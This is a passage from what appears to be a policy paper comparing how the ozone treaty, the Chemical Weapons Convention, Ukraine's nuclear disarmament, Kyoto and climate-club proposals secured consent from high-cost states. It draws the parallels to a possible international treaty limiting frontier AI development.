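The fund pays "agreed incremental costs", the extra costs of doing without the controlled substances. Members drew up an indicative list of these costs that covers the supply of substitutes, their use in manufacturing and their final use, including the conversion of existing factories. The fund covers higher running costs only for a transition period. The Ozone Secretariat describes the funding as an incentive to adopt the new technologies early.

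Suppose a refrigerator factory needs $1 million of new equipment. Its new refrigerant costs $100,000 a year more than CFCs, but the new process saves $40,000 a year elsewhere. If the fund covers running costs for two years, the grant is

$1,000,000 + 2 × ($100,000 − $40,000) = $1,120,000.

From the third year, the factory pays the remaining $60,000 a year itself. (These numbers are invented.) The grant does not compensate the country for lost growth, so it may cover less than the full compliance cost.

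An executive committee of seven members from developing countries and seven from industrial ones approves the money project by project. The sums are often small. In July 2026, Zawya's *United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) secures funding for 43 projects* reported a batch worth $14 million across 22 countries, or about $330,000 per project on average.

Tying payments to itemised costs limits how far a state can hold out for a share of what others gain from its membership, but the two sides still have to bargain over the costs. When the committee discussed closing India's CFC production at a meeting in Beijing in 1999, India had lowered its request to $101 million and the donors would not go above $59 million. They settled on $82 million. China received $150 million for closing its production. India received slightly more per tonne, about $3,600 compared with China's $3,000.

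India was to receive $12 million at once, $22 million over the next two years and $6 million a year from 2002 to 2009. More than half of the money was still unpaid when the phase-out was well under way, so the donors could withhold it if India kept producing. The deterrence condition requires this kind of arrangement.

The fund disappointed developing countries in its early years. India had expected about $2 billion for its phase-out but had received just over $10 million by mid-1995, according to *The phase continues* (Sharma, 1995). By about 1997 the fund had allocated $570 million to projects in more than 100 countries, with China the largest recipient and India the second largest. Down To Earth's *The road ahead* reports that these projects were meant to eliminate about 84,000 tonnes of consumption, weighted by the damage each substance does to ozone, but had eliminated only 20,487 tonnes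 by the end of 1996.

Donors have paid more than $4 billion into the treaty's fund since 1991. They agreed on a record $965 million for 2024–2026, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). In November 2026, members settled on $695 million for 2027–2029. The Ozone Secretariat counts $360 million of this as new money and $335 million as carried over. allAfrica's *Rwanda* reported from the talks that the treaty's expert panel had estimated that between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion was needed. The package covers little more than half of the lower figure. The carried-over money suggests that slow spending has been part of the problem.

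The shortfall suggests that any state takes a risk when it joins a treaty in return for future payments, because donors have less reason to be generous once it has closed its factories. Developing countries gained some protection in London, where members agreed that these countries' ability to comply would depend on whether the promised money and technology arrived. A developing country that does not get enough help can report this, and the other members must then consider the matter before treating the country as in breach.

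### Which instrument won their consent?

The order of events suggests that money and technology mattered most to China and India. The trade restrictions had been in the treaty since 1987, and the ban on imports from non-parties had applied since January 1990, yet both countries were still outside the treaty when the London meeting opened. China then announced that it intended to join. A day later, after negotiators had settled the dispute over technology, India's environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, said she would urge her government to do the same. China acceded in June 1991 and India in June 1992. Seventeen countries acceded between the London meeting and the members' 1991 meeting, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*. Down To Earth calls the fund "pivotal" in securing ratification by developing countries.

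But the sums were small. If India really expected to need $2 billion, the $40 million set aside for its entry would have covered only 2% of that. India may have exaggerated its costs, and it could expect more from the fund later. The threat to its exports may also have made it willing to join for less money.

Barrett, the economist who argued that climate treaties must enforce participation, considers the trade restrictions the most important part of the ozone treaty. He argues that they created a tipping point. Once enough states have joined, each of the others wants to join too. In an invented example, a state trades with 20 others. If it stays out, it loses 1 for each partner that is a member. If it joins, it loses 1 for each partner that is not, plus a compliance cost of 6. The two losses are equal when 13 partners are members. With 10 members, the state loses 10 outside and 16 inside,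 so it stays out. With 15, it loses 15 outside and 11 inside, so it joins.

A payment of 4 reduces the compliance cost to 2 and the break-even point to 11. The payment may be needed only until membership passes the tipping point, because after that the trade losses alone keep states in. Trade restrictions therefore reverse the free-riding problem, in which every additional member makes it more attractive to stay outside. The 1987 treaty also helped to get membership started by entering into force only once at least eleven members, with at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of the controlled substances, had ratified it. Early members therefore knew they would belong to a large trading bloc.

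The threat was also more credible than the climate sanctions that Barrett doubted, because carrying it out helped companies in member countries. Those companies had to pay for the switch to substitutes, so they had reason to want cheap CFC products from non-parties kept out.

Taiwan is a useful test because it faced the trade restrictions without being offered payments or delay. It could not join the treaty because it was not widely recognized as a state, but it followed the industrial countries' timetable for ending CFC use, apparently in large part to protect its exports. This supports Barrett's view, at least for a small economy that depends heavily on trade. China and India could have resisted for longer because they had large home markets.

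Other explanations focus on the treaty's low cost to the countries that led it. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and other countries could make their first cuts the same way at little cost. The American government also had strong reasons to act. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that without controls on CFCs, Americans alive at the time or born by 2075 would suffer over 150 million extra cases of skin cancer and over 3 million extra deaths. It put the cost of complying with the treaty at about $21 billion, and the benefit at over $1 trillion even if no other country took part. Most of that benefit was the value the agency placed on lives saved.

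Industry support came late and was never complete. The American CFC producers' lobby fought regulation until 1986, then backed international controls, which would hold foreign competitors to the same limits. DuPont, the largest producer, still told Congress in 1987 that it saw no imminent crisis, and its chairman wrote in March 1988 that the evidence did not show a need for dramatic cuts.

Cheap substitutes and American self-interest help explain why rich countries formed a large bloc and could afford to pay others to join it, but not why China and India joined, since both expected high costs and neither owned the new technology. Most plausibly, the trade restrictions and the delay reduced how much money the two countries needed in order to agree, and the fund paid that amount. Because members applied all three instruments to both countries at once, we cannot tell from the evidence how much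 each contributed.

### The Kigali Amendment as a second trial

Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. After seven years of negotiations, the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed in October 2016 in Kigali, Rwanda, to cut production and consumption of HFCs. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) describes how they divided themselves into groups with different timetables.

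| Group | Controls begin | Final cut from the group's baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial countries | 2019 | 85% by 2036 |
| Most developing countries, including China and Brazil | 2024 | 80% by 2045 |
| India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and six Gulf states | 2028 | 85% by 2047 |

The ten countries with the latest timetable are mostly hot, and they feared that the cuts would make air conditioning more expensive. They also got a later baseline of average consumption in 2024–2026, instead of the 2020–2022 average used for most developing countries, so the growth between the two periods raises the amount they may consume later.

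The amendment entered into force in 2019. China accepted it in June 2021, India ratified it in September 2021 and the United States ratified it in October 2022. By November 2026, 176 of the treaty's 198 parties had ratified, according to allAfrica. Most of the countries with the latest timetable took longer than India. Saudi Arabia and Pakistan ratified only in 2025, and Iran, Iraq and Qatar still had not. In this group 70% had ratified, compared with 89% of all parties, so the extra time did not fully make up for these countries' reluctance.

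The Kigali Amendment's ban on trading HFCs with non-parties does not start until 2033, yet nearly nine in ten parties to the Montreal Protocol have already accepted the amendment. Payments were available from the start, and the fund has approved first-stage plans worth $174.5 million in 91 countries. This suggests that payments and delay can win wide consent without an immediate trade penalty.

Kigali is an imperfect test, however, because governments know that the ban is coming and an exporter of air conditioners has to plan for it. Governments also had three decades of experience with the fund and earlier phase-outs. Countries negotiating a new treaty would lack that experience, and each would have to decide whether to trust the others' promises to pay.

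The early results are good. Almost all parties have met their first targets, and the Ozone Secretariat reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. But the countries with the latest timetable have not yet had to make any cuts, and they will start just as the fund's budget shrinks.

### The conditions that made it work

*The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre, 2000) calls the treaty both remarkable and "remarkably particular." The treaty's success depended on several conditions, and frontier AI meets only some of them.

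A small number of chemical companies produced CFCs. The treaty defines a country's consumption as its production plus imports minus exports, so governments could calculate it from factory and customs records without inspecting refrigerators. Production of advanced AI chips is at least as concentrated, and restricting access to chips could work as the ozone treaty's trade restrictions did. But counting a country's chips would not show how it uses them.

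CFCs also had substitutes. A country that gave them up could still have refrigerators, usually at a moderate extra cost, which the fund could estimate for each factory. An AI treaty milder than a halt might leave countries with most of what they want from AI, since they could keep using existing systems. A halt offers no substitute for the more capable systems it forbids, and any committee would find it hard to agree on the incremental cost of losing a technological lead.

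The goods that members restricted crossed borders, where customs officers could test a cylinder of gas or open a refrigerator. It was much harder to tell whether a factory had used CFCs to clean a circuit board that no longer contained any, and members decided in 1993 that a ban on such products was not feasible. A trade ban on AI services would face the same difficulty, because a model's answers do not show how much compute its developer used to train it.

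Scientists can detect secret violations by measuring CFCs and HFCs in the atmosphere and comparing the results with what countries report. They have found more HFC-23, an especially potent greenhouse gas that chemical plants produce as a by-product, than the reports account for. In 2026, members responded by encouraging countries to share data voluntarily and asking for more research. Detection has been easier than enforcement, even though almost every state has joined the treaty, but an illegal AI training run would leave no trace comparable to these gases.

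The United States expected to gain from cutting CFCs even if it acted alone, so it did not need to be paid and could help pay others. By contrast, a country that stopped frontier AI development alone could lose its lead, so the state that would have to lead an AI treaty may itself have high compliance costs.

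## Two disarmament cases: chemical weapons and Ukraine's nuclear arsenal

When governments negotiated a ban on chemical weapons, the United States and Russia faced high compliance costs because they held by far the largest stockpiles. A ban without them would have achieved little. In the same years, both countries were trying to persuade Ukraine to give up the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union. All three states consented to binding treaties. Russia and the United States finished destroying their chemical weapons many years late. Ukraine disarmed on time but did not get the security it had hoped for.

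### A ban with ten years to comply

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force on 29 April 1997. Members may not develop, produce, acquire, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, and must destroy any they have. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verifies the destruction.

Russia declared 39,967 metric tons of chemical agents, including mustard gas, sarin and VX, according to Arms Control Today's *Russia Destroys Last Chemical Weapons* (2017). SIPRI's *Celebrating a milestone* adds that this figure excludes the weight of the munitions. The United States once had more than 30,000 tons (The Vibes, *US completes destruction of its remaining chemical weapons*, 2023). Possessor states had declared a total of 70,494 metric tons by late 2017, according to the Russian news agency TASS, and Russia and the United States had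 held nearly all of it.

The treaty's bans on making and using chemical weapons applied to each member immediately, and only the destruction of existing weapons was delayed. Under its rules on the *Order of destruction*, a state had to start destroying its most dangerous weapons within two years of joining and finish within ten years of the treaty's entry into force (by April 2007). The rules also require "levelling out", in which larger stockpiles are reduced towards the size of smaller ones so that no state becomes much weaker than the others while it disarms. Members could extend the final deadline once, by up to five years, according to *Information About the Convention* from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

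A long delay did little harm here, because old shells in a guarded depot are not very dangerous if their owner has stopped making and using them. An AI treaty could likewise stop new training runs immediately and allow several years to register or dismantle data centres. Delaying the halt to training would be much riskier, since developers could use the time to build stronger systems.

Russia built seven plants to destroy its chemical weapons and spent billions of dollars over two decades, according to the Associated Press report *Russia reports destruction of all remaining chemical weapons* (Isachenkov, 2017). *The Case Against the Chemical Weapons Convention* (National Center for Public Policy Research, 1997) had predicted that Russia was unlikely to ratify the treaty without a commitment of billions of dollars in American aid. Russia ratified it in November 1997, before most of the foreign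 money for its plants arrived. The United States, Germany and others later helped pay for the plants, and the OPCW (2017) thanked the donors when Russia finished. The aid may therefore have done more to make compliance possible than to win Russia's consent.

Some of the disposal costs would have arisen even without the treaty. The two countries had agreed in 1990 to destroy chemical weapons under a bilateral deal (though the same opponents complained that Russia was refusing to implement it), and the American disposal programme had begun before the treaty took effect. The participation condition counts only the costs that a state could avoid by staying out. For the United States, which was going to destroy much of its stockpile anyway, these were smaller than the size of the stockpile suggests.

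### Lost sales and the American ratification

Like the ozone treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts trade with non-parties. It sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemicals that states have used as weapons, or that pose a high risk and have little or no peaceful use. According to the World Trade Organization (WTO), members may transfer these only to other members. This rule cost companies little because hardly anyone traded such chemicals. The other two schedules include chemicals with ordinary industrial uses. Members could no longer trade Schedule 2 chemicals with non-parties from April 2000, and they had to obtain a certificate of peaceful use before exporting Schedule 3 chemicals to them.

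In early 1997, the US Senate had not yet approved the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which would enter into force in April with or without the United States. If the Senate refused, restrictions meant for "rogue states" would fall on American companies. In *Industry strongly supports CWC*, the White House Working Group on the CWC cited a Chemical Manufacturers Association estimate that $600 million a year in sales was at risk. The group's *Industry, business support CWC* gives the figure as $500–600 million in two-way trade, which would include imports. Even $600 million was only about 1% of the $60 billion in annual exports that the association's president, Fred Webber, mentioned in a letter quoted in *Business backs the CWC*.

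But joining would cost the companies even less. The administration expected the treaty to cover fewer than 2,000 companies, and more than 90% would only have to fill out a two-page form each year. About 140 would probably face routine inspections. Webber appeared before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 15 April, and nine days later the Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, seven more than the two-thirds it needed.

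It is hard to say how many of those votes the industry changed. The estimates of lost sales came from people campaigning for ratification, and senators also had military and diplomatic reasons to vote for the treaty. Still, the trade restrictions gave a large industry a reason to lobby for a treaty that would subject it to inspections.

This worked because the treaty banned weapons, which the companies did not depend on, and threatened their sales of ordinary chemicals. The leading AI developers would be in the opposite position, because a compute ceiling would limit their main product. Chip suppliers and cloud companies are closer to the chemical industry's position. They might support a mild treaty to keep their access to members' markets, but a halt could cost them more in lost demand than exclusion from those markets would.

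### The missed deadlines

| | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Original deadline | April 2007 | April 2007 |
| Latest extension under the treaty | April 2012 | April 2012 |
| Completion | 27 September 2017 | 7 July 2023 |
| Delay after the original deadline | About 10 years | About 16 years |

Neither country met even the extended deadline. The United States finished almost three months before a third target date, September 2023.

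Neither Russia nor the United States faced much of a penalty for being late. When Russia finished, President Putin criticised the United States for missing its deadlines, as *Blasting U.S., Putin Orders Destruction of Russia's Last Chemical Weapons* (The Moscow Times, 2017) reported. When the United States finished, *US* (2023), from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), noted with approval that it had done so ahead of schedule, referring to the September deadline. The OPCW (2023) also congratulated the United States.

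There were good reasons for this leniency. Both states were still destroying weapons under inspection, and the OPCW had verified the destruction of 96.3% of all declared stockpiles by the time Russia finished. Expelling either one for being late would not have sped up the destruction of the remaining weapons. Sanctions on the two largest military powers would also have been expensive for whoever imposed them.

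The ten-year schedule probably made consent easier, since no government could have honestly promised to destroy 40,000 tons of chemical agent in a year or two. The leniency that followed further reduced the burden of joining. Any state that accepts a phased obligation may now expect the same leniency, so the other parties should place less value on its promise. Late chemical disarmament did little harm to the other parties. In AI, where Chinese models trail American ones by months, even a one-year delay in obeying a limit could change which country leads. An AI treaty would therefore need to tie a payment or another benefit to each step, as the ozone fund did when it paid India in instalments.

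A state could destroy all its declared weapons on time and still have undeclared ones. In March 2018, less than six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile, Britain accused it of poisoning a former Russian spy in Salisbury with a nerve agent known as Novichok. The OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the substance, while Russia denied responsibility. If Britain was right, the participation condition held for Russia but the deterrence condition did not.

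### What Ukraine held and what it controlled

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its territory. Pifer (2011), in *The Trilateral Process*, counts 176 intercontinental missiles, 44 bombers and about 1,900 strategic (long-range) warheads, more than Britain, France and China had between them. Ukraine also had about 2,500 shorter-range tactical warheads, but these had gone to Russia by May 1992. Pifer is a former American ambassador to Ukraine, and his account is mostly favourable to the deal American diplomats brokered.

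Ukraine had physical custody of the weapons but could not freely use them. Its soldiers guarded the storage bunkers and staffed the missile launch posts, but both governments said a launch required orders from the Russian rocket forces' headquarters as well as the Ukrainian president. American officials thought Ukraine might be technically able to bypass this arrangement. The Russians had also removed the firing devices from the warheads in storage.

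Shortly after independence, Ukrainian officers and officials spent a day discussing whether to keep some of the weapons. The warheads had a service life of no more than 10 to 15 years, and many would expire before 2000. Ukraine had no test site, no data from Soviet tests and no obvious way to produce tritium, a radioactive gas that boosts an explosion and has to be replaced as it decays. The officials expected a nuclear infrastructure to cost billions of dollars, perhaps tens of billions, and to damage relations with the West without helping much in political disputes with Moscow.

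The government never published this review. Pifer suggests that publishing it might have weakened the government's bargaining position. This is plausible, because what other states will offer for a state's consent depends on what they believe it would do without a deal. American diplomats made the weapons look even more valuable by discussing little else with Ukraine in the first two years of relations.

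### The Trilateral Statement

In May 1992, Ukraine signed the Lisbon Protocol, which made it a party to START I, the treaty cutting American and Soviet strategic weapons. The protocol also committed it to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as a state without nuclear weapons "in the shortest possible time". But Ukraine wanted to settle the terms first. It asked for security guarantees, payment for the uranium in the warheads, help with the cost of dismantling missiles, and a say in how the weapons would be eliminated.

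Ukraine and Russia reached a deal in September 1993, but it collapsed almost immediately. In November, Ukraine's parliament approved START I with conditions, including that Ukraine had to eliminate only 36% of its launchers and 42% of its warheads. The United States and Russia refused to accept this partial ratification.

Presidents Clinton, Yeltsin and Kravchuk signed the Trilateral Statement in Moscow on 14 January 1994. Ukraine agreed to send every strategic warhead to Russia, which would remove the highly enriched uranium and, in return, supply fuel rods for Ukraine's nuclear power stations. The United States promised at least $175 million for dismantling missiles, bombers and silos, and advanced Russia $60 million so that fuel deliveries could start.

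The three presidents put two promises in private letters. Ukraine would hand over the last warhead by 1 June 1996, a date that Kravchuk wanted to keep from critics at home. Russia would compensate Ukraine for the tactical warheads, but it did not want other former Soviet republics to find out and ask for the same. The two governments later settled on a debt write-off of $400–520 million. Ukraine owed Russia $1.5–2 billion for natural gas and was unlikely to be able to pay, so the write-off cost Russia less than its face value. In an AI treaty, paying one state with high compliance costs could lead others to make similar claims, and the payment would be harder to keep secret if legislatures had to approve it.

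Washington used pressure as well as payment. It made clear that closer relations depended on progress with the weapons. When Kravchuk had second thoughts two days before the signing, Clinton warned him that backing out could do major damage to relations between their countries. This was in effect a sanction for staying out, and Ukraine was particularly vulnerable to it because its economy was collapsing and it wanted Western support against Russia.

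### The Budapest Memorandum

Ukraine's parliament approved accession to the NPT in November 1994, but its resolution described Ukraine as an owner of nuclear weapons. Diplomats settled this with a covering note stating that Ukraine was joining as a non-nuclear state. On 5 December, in Budapest, President Kuchma handed over the accession documents, and Ukraine, Russia, Britain and the United States signed a memorandum on Ukraine's security.

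The three nuclear powers promised to respect Ukraine's independence and borders, to refrain from force and economic coercion, and not to use nuclear weapons against it. According to the Encyclopedia of Ukraine's *Budapest Memorandum*, they also promised to turn to the United Nations if Ukraine became a victim of aggression, but the memorandum's own wording is generally read as limiting that promise to attacks or threats involving nuclear weapons. The signatories agreed to consult one another if questions arose about these commitments, but none of the three powers promised to defend Ukraine.

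American officials wanted to avoid a treaty that would need the Senate's approval, so they kept the commitments political and called them "assurances", not "guarantees". Ukrainian and Russian use one word for both. During the drafting of the Trilateral Statement, the American delegation therefore put on record that this word would have the weaker meaning of "assurance", and the other two delegations agreed.

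Most of the assurances also repeated earlier commitments. The United States and Russia had already accepted the principles on borders and force in the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, and the American promise not to use nuclear weapons applied to nearly all non-nuclear members of the NPT. A benefit that a state would receive anyway does not help meet the participation condition. Ukraine did gain the consultation clause and a document with political weight, which it published among its international treaties. But it had accepted a binding obligation to remain without nuclear weapons in return for security promises that the United States did not regard as legally binding.

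### Why staged payments worked and security promises did not

Ukraine faced a commitment problem like that of the developing countries that closed CFC factories in return for future payments. It had to act first, and the other side might later have no reason to keep its promises. Once Ukraine had handed over its warheads, it could not take them back if the other side broke a promise.

Suppose a state values its weapons at 10, after subtracting the cost of keeping them. It is offered an immediate payment of 4 and a security promise that would be worth 12 if kept. If *q* is the probability that the promise will be kept, the state should accept only if

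4 + 12*q* ≥ 10,

or *q* ≥ 0.5. If the state puts *q* at only 0.25, the promise is worth 3 to it, and the immediate payment would have to rise to 7. (These numbers are invented.) Doubts about future benefits therefore make a side payment more expensive, even if the payers fully intend to keep their word.

The negotiators solved this problem for the reactor fuel by scheduling monthly shipments of warheads and fuel in parallel. In the first ten months, Ukraine was to send at least 200 warheads while Russia supplied fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium. Ukraine shipped 60 warheads, about 3% of its strategic total, in March 1994, and the fuel began to arrive by April. If Russia had sent nothing, Ukraine could have stopped after giving up only a small part of its arsenal.

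Ukraine had held back warheads as leverage before. In March 1992, it halted the transfer of tactical warheads, saying it had no proof that Russia was dismantling them, and Russia then agreed to let Ukrainians observe the dismantling. In May 1996, a dispute over the debt write-off put the final shipments at risk, but the two governments settled it in time. After the last trains left on 31 May, Ukraine could no longer withhold warheads if Russia broke a promise.

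| Promise to Ukraine | When it fell due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor fuel | Alongside the warhead transfers, 1994–1996 | Russia delivered it, with brief delays |
| Debt relief for tactical warheads | Before the transfers ended | The two governments settled a last-minute dispute in May 1996 |
| Dismantlement aid | As Ukraine removed missiles, silos and bombers, until 2001 | The United States provided it |
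| Respect for borders and no use of force | Indefinitely | Russia broke the promise in 2014 and 2022 |

The promise of security could not be fulfilled in monthly shipments, because its value depended on how Russia would behave decades later, under leaders who had not signed the memorandum. Disarmament also made Ukraine easier to attack. The United States and Britain could have made the promise more credible by committing to defend Ukraine, but this would have been far more expensive for them than fuel or aid. American officials had rejected Ukraine's request for a treaty on security guarantees as early as July 1993.

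### How 2014 and 2022 changed the reading

Until 2014, the arrangement looked like a success. Pifer called it a "win-win-win" solution in 2011 and thought its lessons might be useful in talks with North Korea and Iran. Ukraine had become one of the largest recipients of American aid by the late 1990s and had built a formal partnership with NATO. Pifer wrote that few people at the time of the deal had seen a risk of a major military clash with Russia.

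Russia seized Crimea in early 2014. Ukraine called for consultations under the memorandum, but Russia did not attend. That October, Ukraine registered the document with the United Nations, which published it as *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty* (1994). Registration let Ukraine publicly treat the text as an international agreement, but it could not add the duty to defend Ukraine that the signatories had left out. In February 2022, days before the full-scale invasion, President Zelensky said that three attempts to convene the signatories had failed, and that if a fourth failed, Ukraine would have every right to doubt the whole 1994 package.

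The invasions made it much harder to argue that political assurances were an adequate return for disarmament. Western governments sent Ukraine weapons and imposed sanctions on Russia, going well beyond what the memorandum required. But they chose to do so in response to the attacks, and Ukraine could not have counted on this help in 1994. Other states considering an irreversible concession now have reason to ask for a defence treaty, or for more of the promised benefits in advance.

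### Could Ukraine have kept the weapons?

Whether Ukraine was wrong to give up the weapons depends on what it would have had without the deal. Supporters of keeping them could argue that Ukraine had physical custody, skilled engineers and a factory in Pavlohrad that had built the SS-24, the more modern of the two missile types. One member of parliament proposed keeping the SS-24s for up to 14 years. Some officials in the first Bush administration also saw merit in a Ukrainian deterrent against Russia, but Secretary of State James Baker disagreed and nobody in the government challenged him.

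Pifer considers the costs prohibitive. Of the 176 missiles, 130 were older SS-19s that depended on Russian factories for maintenance, and Ukraine would have had to replace its ageing warheads without Russian help. Its economy was collapsing, Russia was unwilling to tolerate a nuclear neighbour, and the West would have withheld support. A crisis might have come before Ukraine had reliable weapons.

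The invasions undermined his claim that the weapons offered little or no benefit, because a working deterrent might have been very valuable in 2014. They did not affect his other claim, that the warheads had a limited life and would be expensive to replace. Ukraine probably could not have had a reliable independent arsenal within a few years, though it might have built one eventually at great expense. If so, it was reasonable to trade away weapons that were losing value, but Ukraine received too little security in return.

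A state that paused frontier AI development would be in a better position than Ukraine in one respect, because it could keep its chips and engineers and resume work if the others stopped paying. This ability to restart would worry the other parties, who might demand that it destroy or export some of its chips. It would then face Ukraine's problem, and would have reason to insist on giving up each batch of chips only as the matching payment arrived. Staging could not protect a leading developer from a rival that caught up in secret during the pause, because resuming work would not restore the developer's lead.

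## When the high-cost state is the strongest: Kyoto, the shipping levy and the minimum tax

Ukraine gave up its weapons partly because it needed Western support. The United States is much harder to pressure. It refused to join the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, helped to stall a charge on emissions from ships, and won an exemption for its companies from a global minimum tax. In each case it considered its own costs too high. The Kyoto Protocol did not penalize countries for staying out. The shipping and tax agreements would have imposed costs even on countries that rejected them, and the United States responded with threats of its own.

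### Why the United States refused Kyoto

The Kyoto Protocol, adopted in December 1997, set binding limits on industrial countries' greenhouse gas emissions for 2008–2012. The United States was to emit 7% less than in 1990, but by 2000 its emissions were more than a tenth above the 1990 level. Developing countries, including China and India, had no targets.

The US Senate had objected to such a deal before the negotiators finished it. In July 1997, it passed the Byrd-Hagel resolution 95 to 0, opposing any agreement that limited industrial countries' emissions without setting specific commitments for developing countries in the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. Senators worried that factories and jobs would move to countries without limits. The ozone treaty had also been lenient with developing countries, but it set a date by which they had to comply. Kyoto set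 no such date, so American companies could not count on their foreign competitors facing the same costs later.

The Clinton administration signed the protocol in 1998 but never submitted it to the Senate, where it would have needed a two-thirds majority. In March 2001, President George W. Bush rejected it, arguing that it exempted 80% of the world and would hurt the American economy.

The size of that harm was uncertain. In 1998, White House economists estimated the cost at about 0.1% of GDP, assuming that American companies could buy cheap emission allowances abroad. The government's Energy Information Administration calculated that the loss in 2010 could reach about 4% of GDP if the country had to make nearly all the cuts at home. Staying out cost nothing, and the United States could still benefit from other countries' cuts.

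### What Russia received for joining

The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only after at least 55 countries had ratified it, including industrial countries that produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States produced about 36% and Russia about 17%. The other industrial countries together produced only about 47%, so once the United States refused to ratify, the protocol could not take effect without Russia.

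Russia's compliance cost was close to zero. Its target was to keep emissions at the 1990 level, and they had already fallen by about a third when Soviet industry collapsed. It could also sell its surplus allowances, although these lost much of their value when the United States, the largest expected buyer, pulled out. Other countries offered more. In 2001, they nearly doubled the credit Russia could claim for carbon absorbed by its forests. In May 2004, the European Union (EU) settled its terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization (WTO), and President Putin said this would help the protocol's chances in Russia. Russia ratified the protocol that November, and it entered into force in February 2005.

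The side payments won over Russia, which had a veto but not high compliance costs. Russia could ask for a lot because the others needed its ratification. It is less clear how much Russia eventually gained, since it sold few of its surplus allowances and did not enter the WTO until 2012.

An AI treaty might similarly take effect only once certain states had ratified it. This would reassure each of them, as the ozone treaty's threshold did, but it would also let each one hold out for payment, even if the treaty would cost it little.

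### Canada's withdrawal

Canada ratified the protocol in December 2002 and promised to cut its emissions to 6% below the 1990 level. By 2010 they were about 17% above that level. Canada could still have complied by buying allowances from other countries, but its environment minister, Peter Kent, said this would cost 14 billion Canadian dollars.

The parties had agreed that a country exceeding its limit by 100 million tonnes would have to make up 130 million in the next period and could not sell allowances in the meantime. This penalty could work only if the country accepted a target for the next period, and any party could leave on a year's notice. Canada gave notice in December 2011. Its withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, about two weeks before the first period ended, and it incurred no penalty.

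A harsher penalty would only have given Canada more reason to leave. The four months' notice that Finke recommends for a compute ceiling would create the same problem, because a state that expected inspectors to catch it could give notice and leave the treaty before the others had agreed on a response.

### A club that taxes outsiders

The economist William Nordhaus concluded that a climate treaty must penalize countries for staying out. In a lecture described in IIASA's *William Nordhaus a new model for climate treaties* (2014), he said that countries dropped out of Kyoto one by one once cutting emissions became costly, because there was no penalty for leaving. Only Canada formally withdrew. Japan, Russia and New Zealand remained parties but accepted no new targets after 2012.

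Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, proposed that a group of countries agree on a minimum carbon price, such as $25 per tonne of carbon dioxide, and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff would not depend on how much carbon went into each product, because its purpose is to make countries join. A tariff on carbon content would not cover most emissions. The United States, for example, exports less than 1% of the electricity it generates, so such a tariff would barely affect its coal-fired power stations.

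Without a club, each country in his model sets a carbon price that reflects only the damage it suffers. If a tonne of emissions does $25 of damage worldwide and a country bears a tenth of it, that country's best price is $2.50. Joining the club means raising the price to $25.

The model divides the world into 15 regions, some of them single countries. Nordhaus tests four carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 with tariffs from 0% to 10%. He counts a club's membership as stable only if no region or group of regions acting together would gain by joining or leaving. He gives the example of the United States deciding whether to join a club with a $25 carbon price that the other high-income countries have already joined.

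| American decision | Cost of cutting emissions | Benefit from less climate damage | Effect of tariffs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tariff, joins | −11.9 | 10.7 | 0 | −1.2 |
| No tariff, stays out | −0.3 | 7.3 | 0 | 7.0 |
| 4% tariff, joins | −11.9 | 10.7 | 36.7 | 35.5 |
| 4% tariff, stays out | −0.3 | 7.3 | −15.6 | −8.6 |

*Billions of 2011 dollars a year.*

The United States is better off by $8.2 billion a year outside the club if there is no tariff, but by $44.1 billion a year inside it if there is one. About 70% of this change comes from the $36.7 billion that the United States would gain by levying tariffs on countries still outside. The other 30% comes from the penalty it would face for staying out. The $36.7 billion gain would shrink as more countries joined, and the estimate assumes no retaliatory tariffs.

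No region joined at any carbon price when the tariff was zero. Even when Nordhaus started the model with a coalition of the industrial countries that had Kyoto targets, the coalition always collapsed without a tariff. At carbon prices of $12.50 and $25, a 2% tariff brought in every region, and at $50, a 5% tariff achieved more than 90% of the possible gains. But at $100, even a 10% tariff left some regions outside. With medium tariffs, so few regions joined at this price that the average carbon price worldwide was lower than with a $50 target.

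The higher target fails because it raises the cost of joining without raising the tariff's cost to states that stay out. An AI treaty would face the same limit. A trade penalty that persuades a state to report incidents or test its models may be far too small to persuade it to stop frontier development.

### What happens when outsiders retaliate

Nordhaus assumes that non-members do not retaliate. He proposes amending international trade law to allow the club's tariffs and forbid retaliation against them. But the amendments would not bind the United States, the country best able to retaliate, unless it accepted them. He presents his results as an extended example rather than a concrete proposal, and warns of the danger to the world trading system.

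An invented example shows how much depends on this assumption. Ten identical states trade with one another. Each tariff costs the targeted state 2 and earns the levying state 1. Three states have formed a club, and a fourth is deciding whether to join. If nobody retaliates, the fourth state gains 6 by joining, because it can levy tariffs on the six remaining outsiders. If it stays out, it loses 6 to the three members' tariffs. Joining is therefore better by 12, before counting the compliance cost.

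Now suppose outsiders answer every tariff with one of their own, and each trade dispute brings the state a net loss of 1. Joining starts six disputes and staying out involves three, so the state is now better off outside by 3. If the club already had seven members, joining would mean two disputes and staying out seven, so joining would be better by 5.

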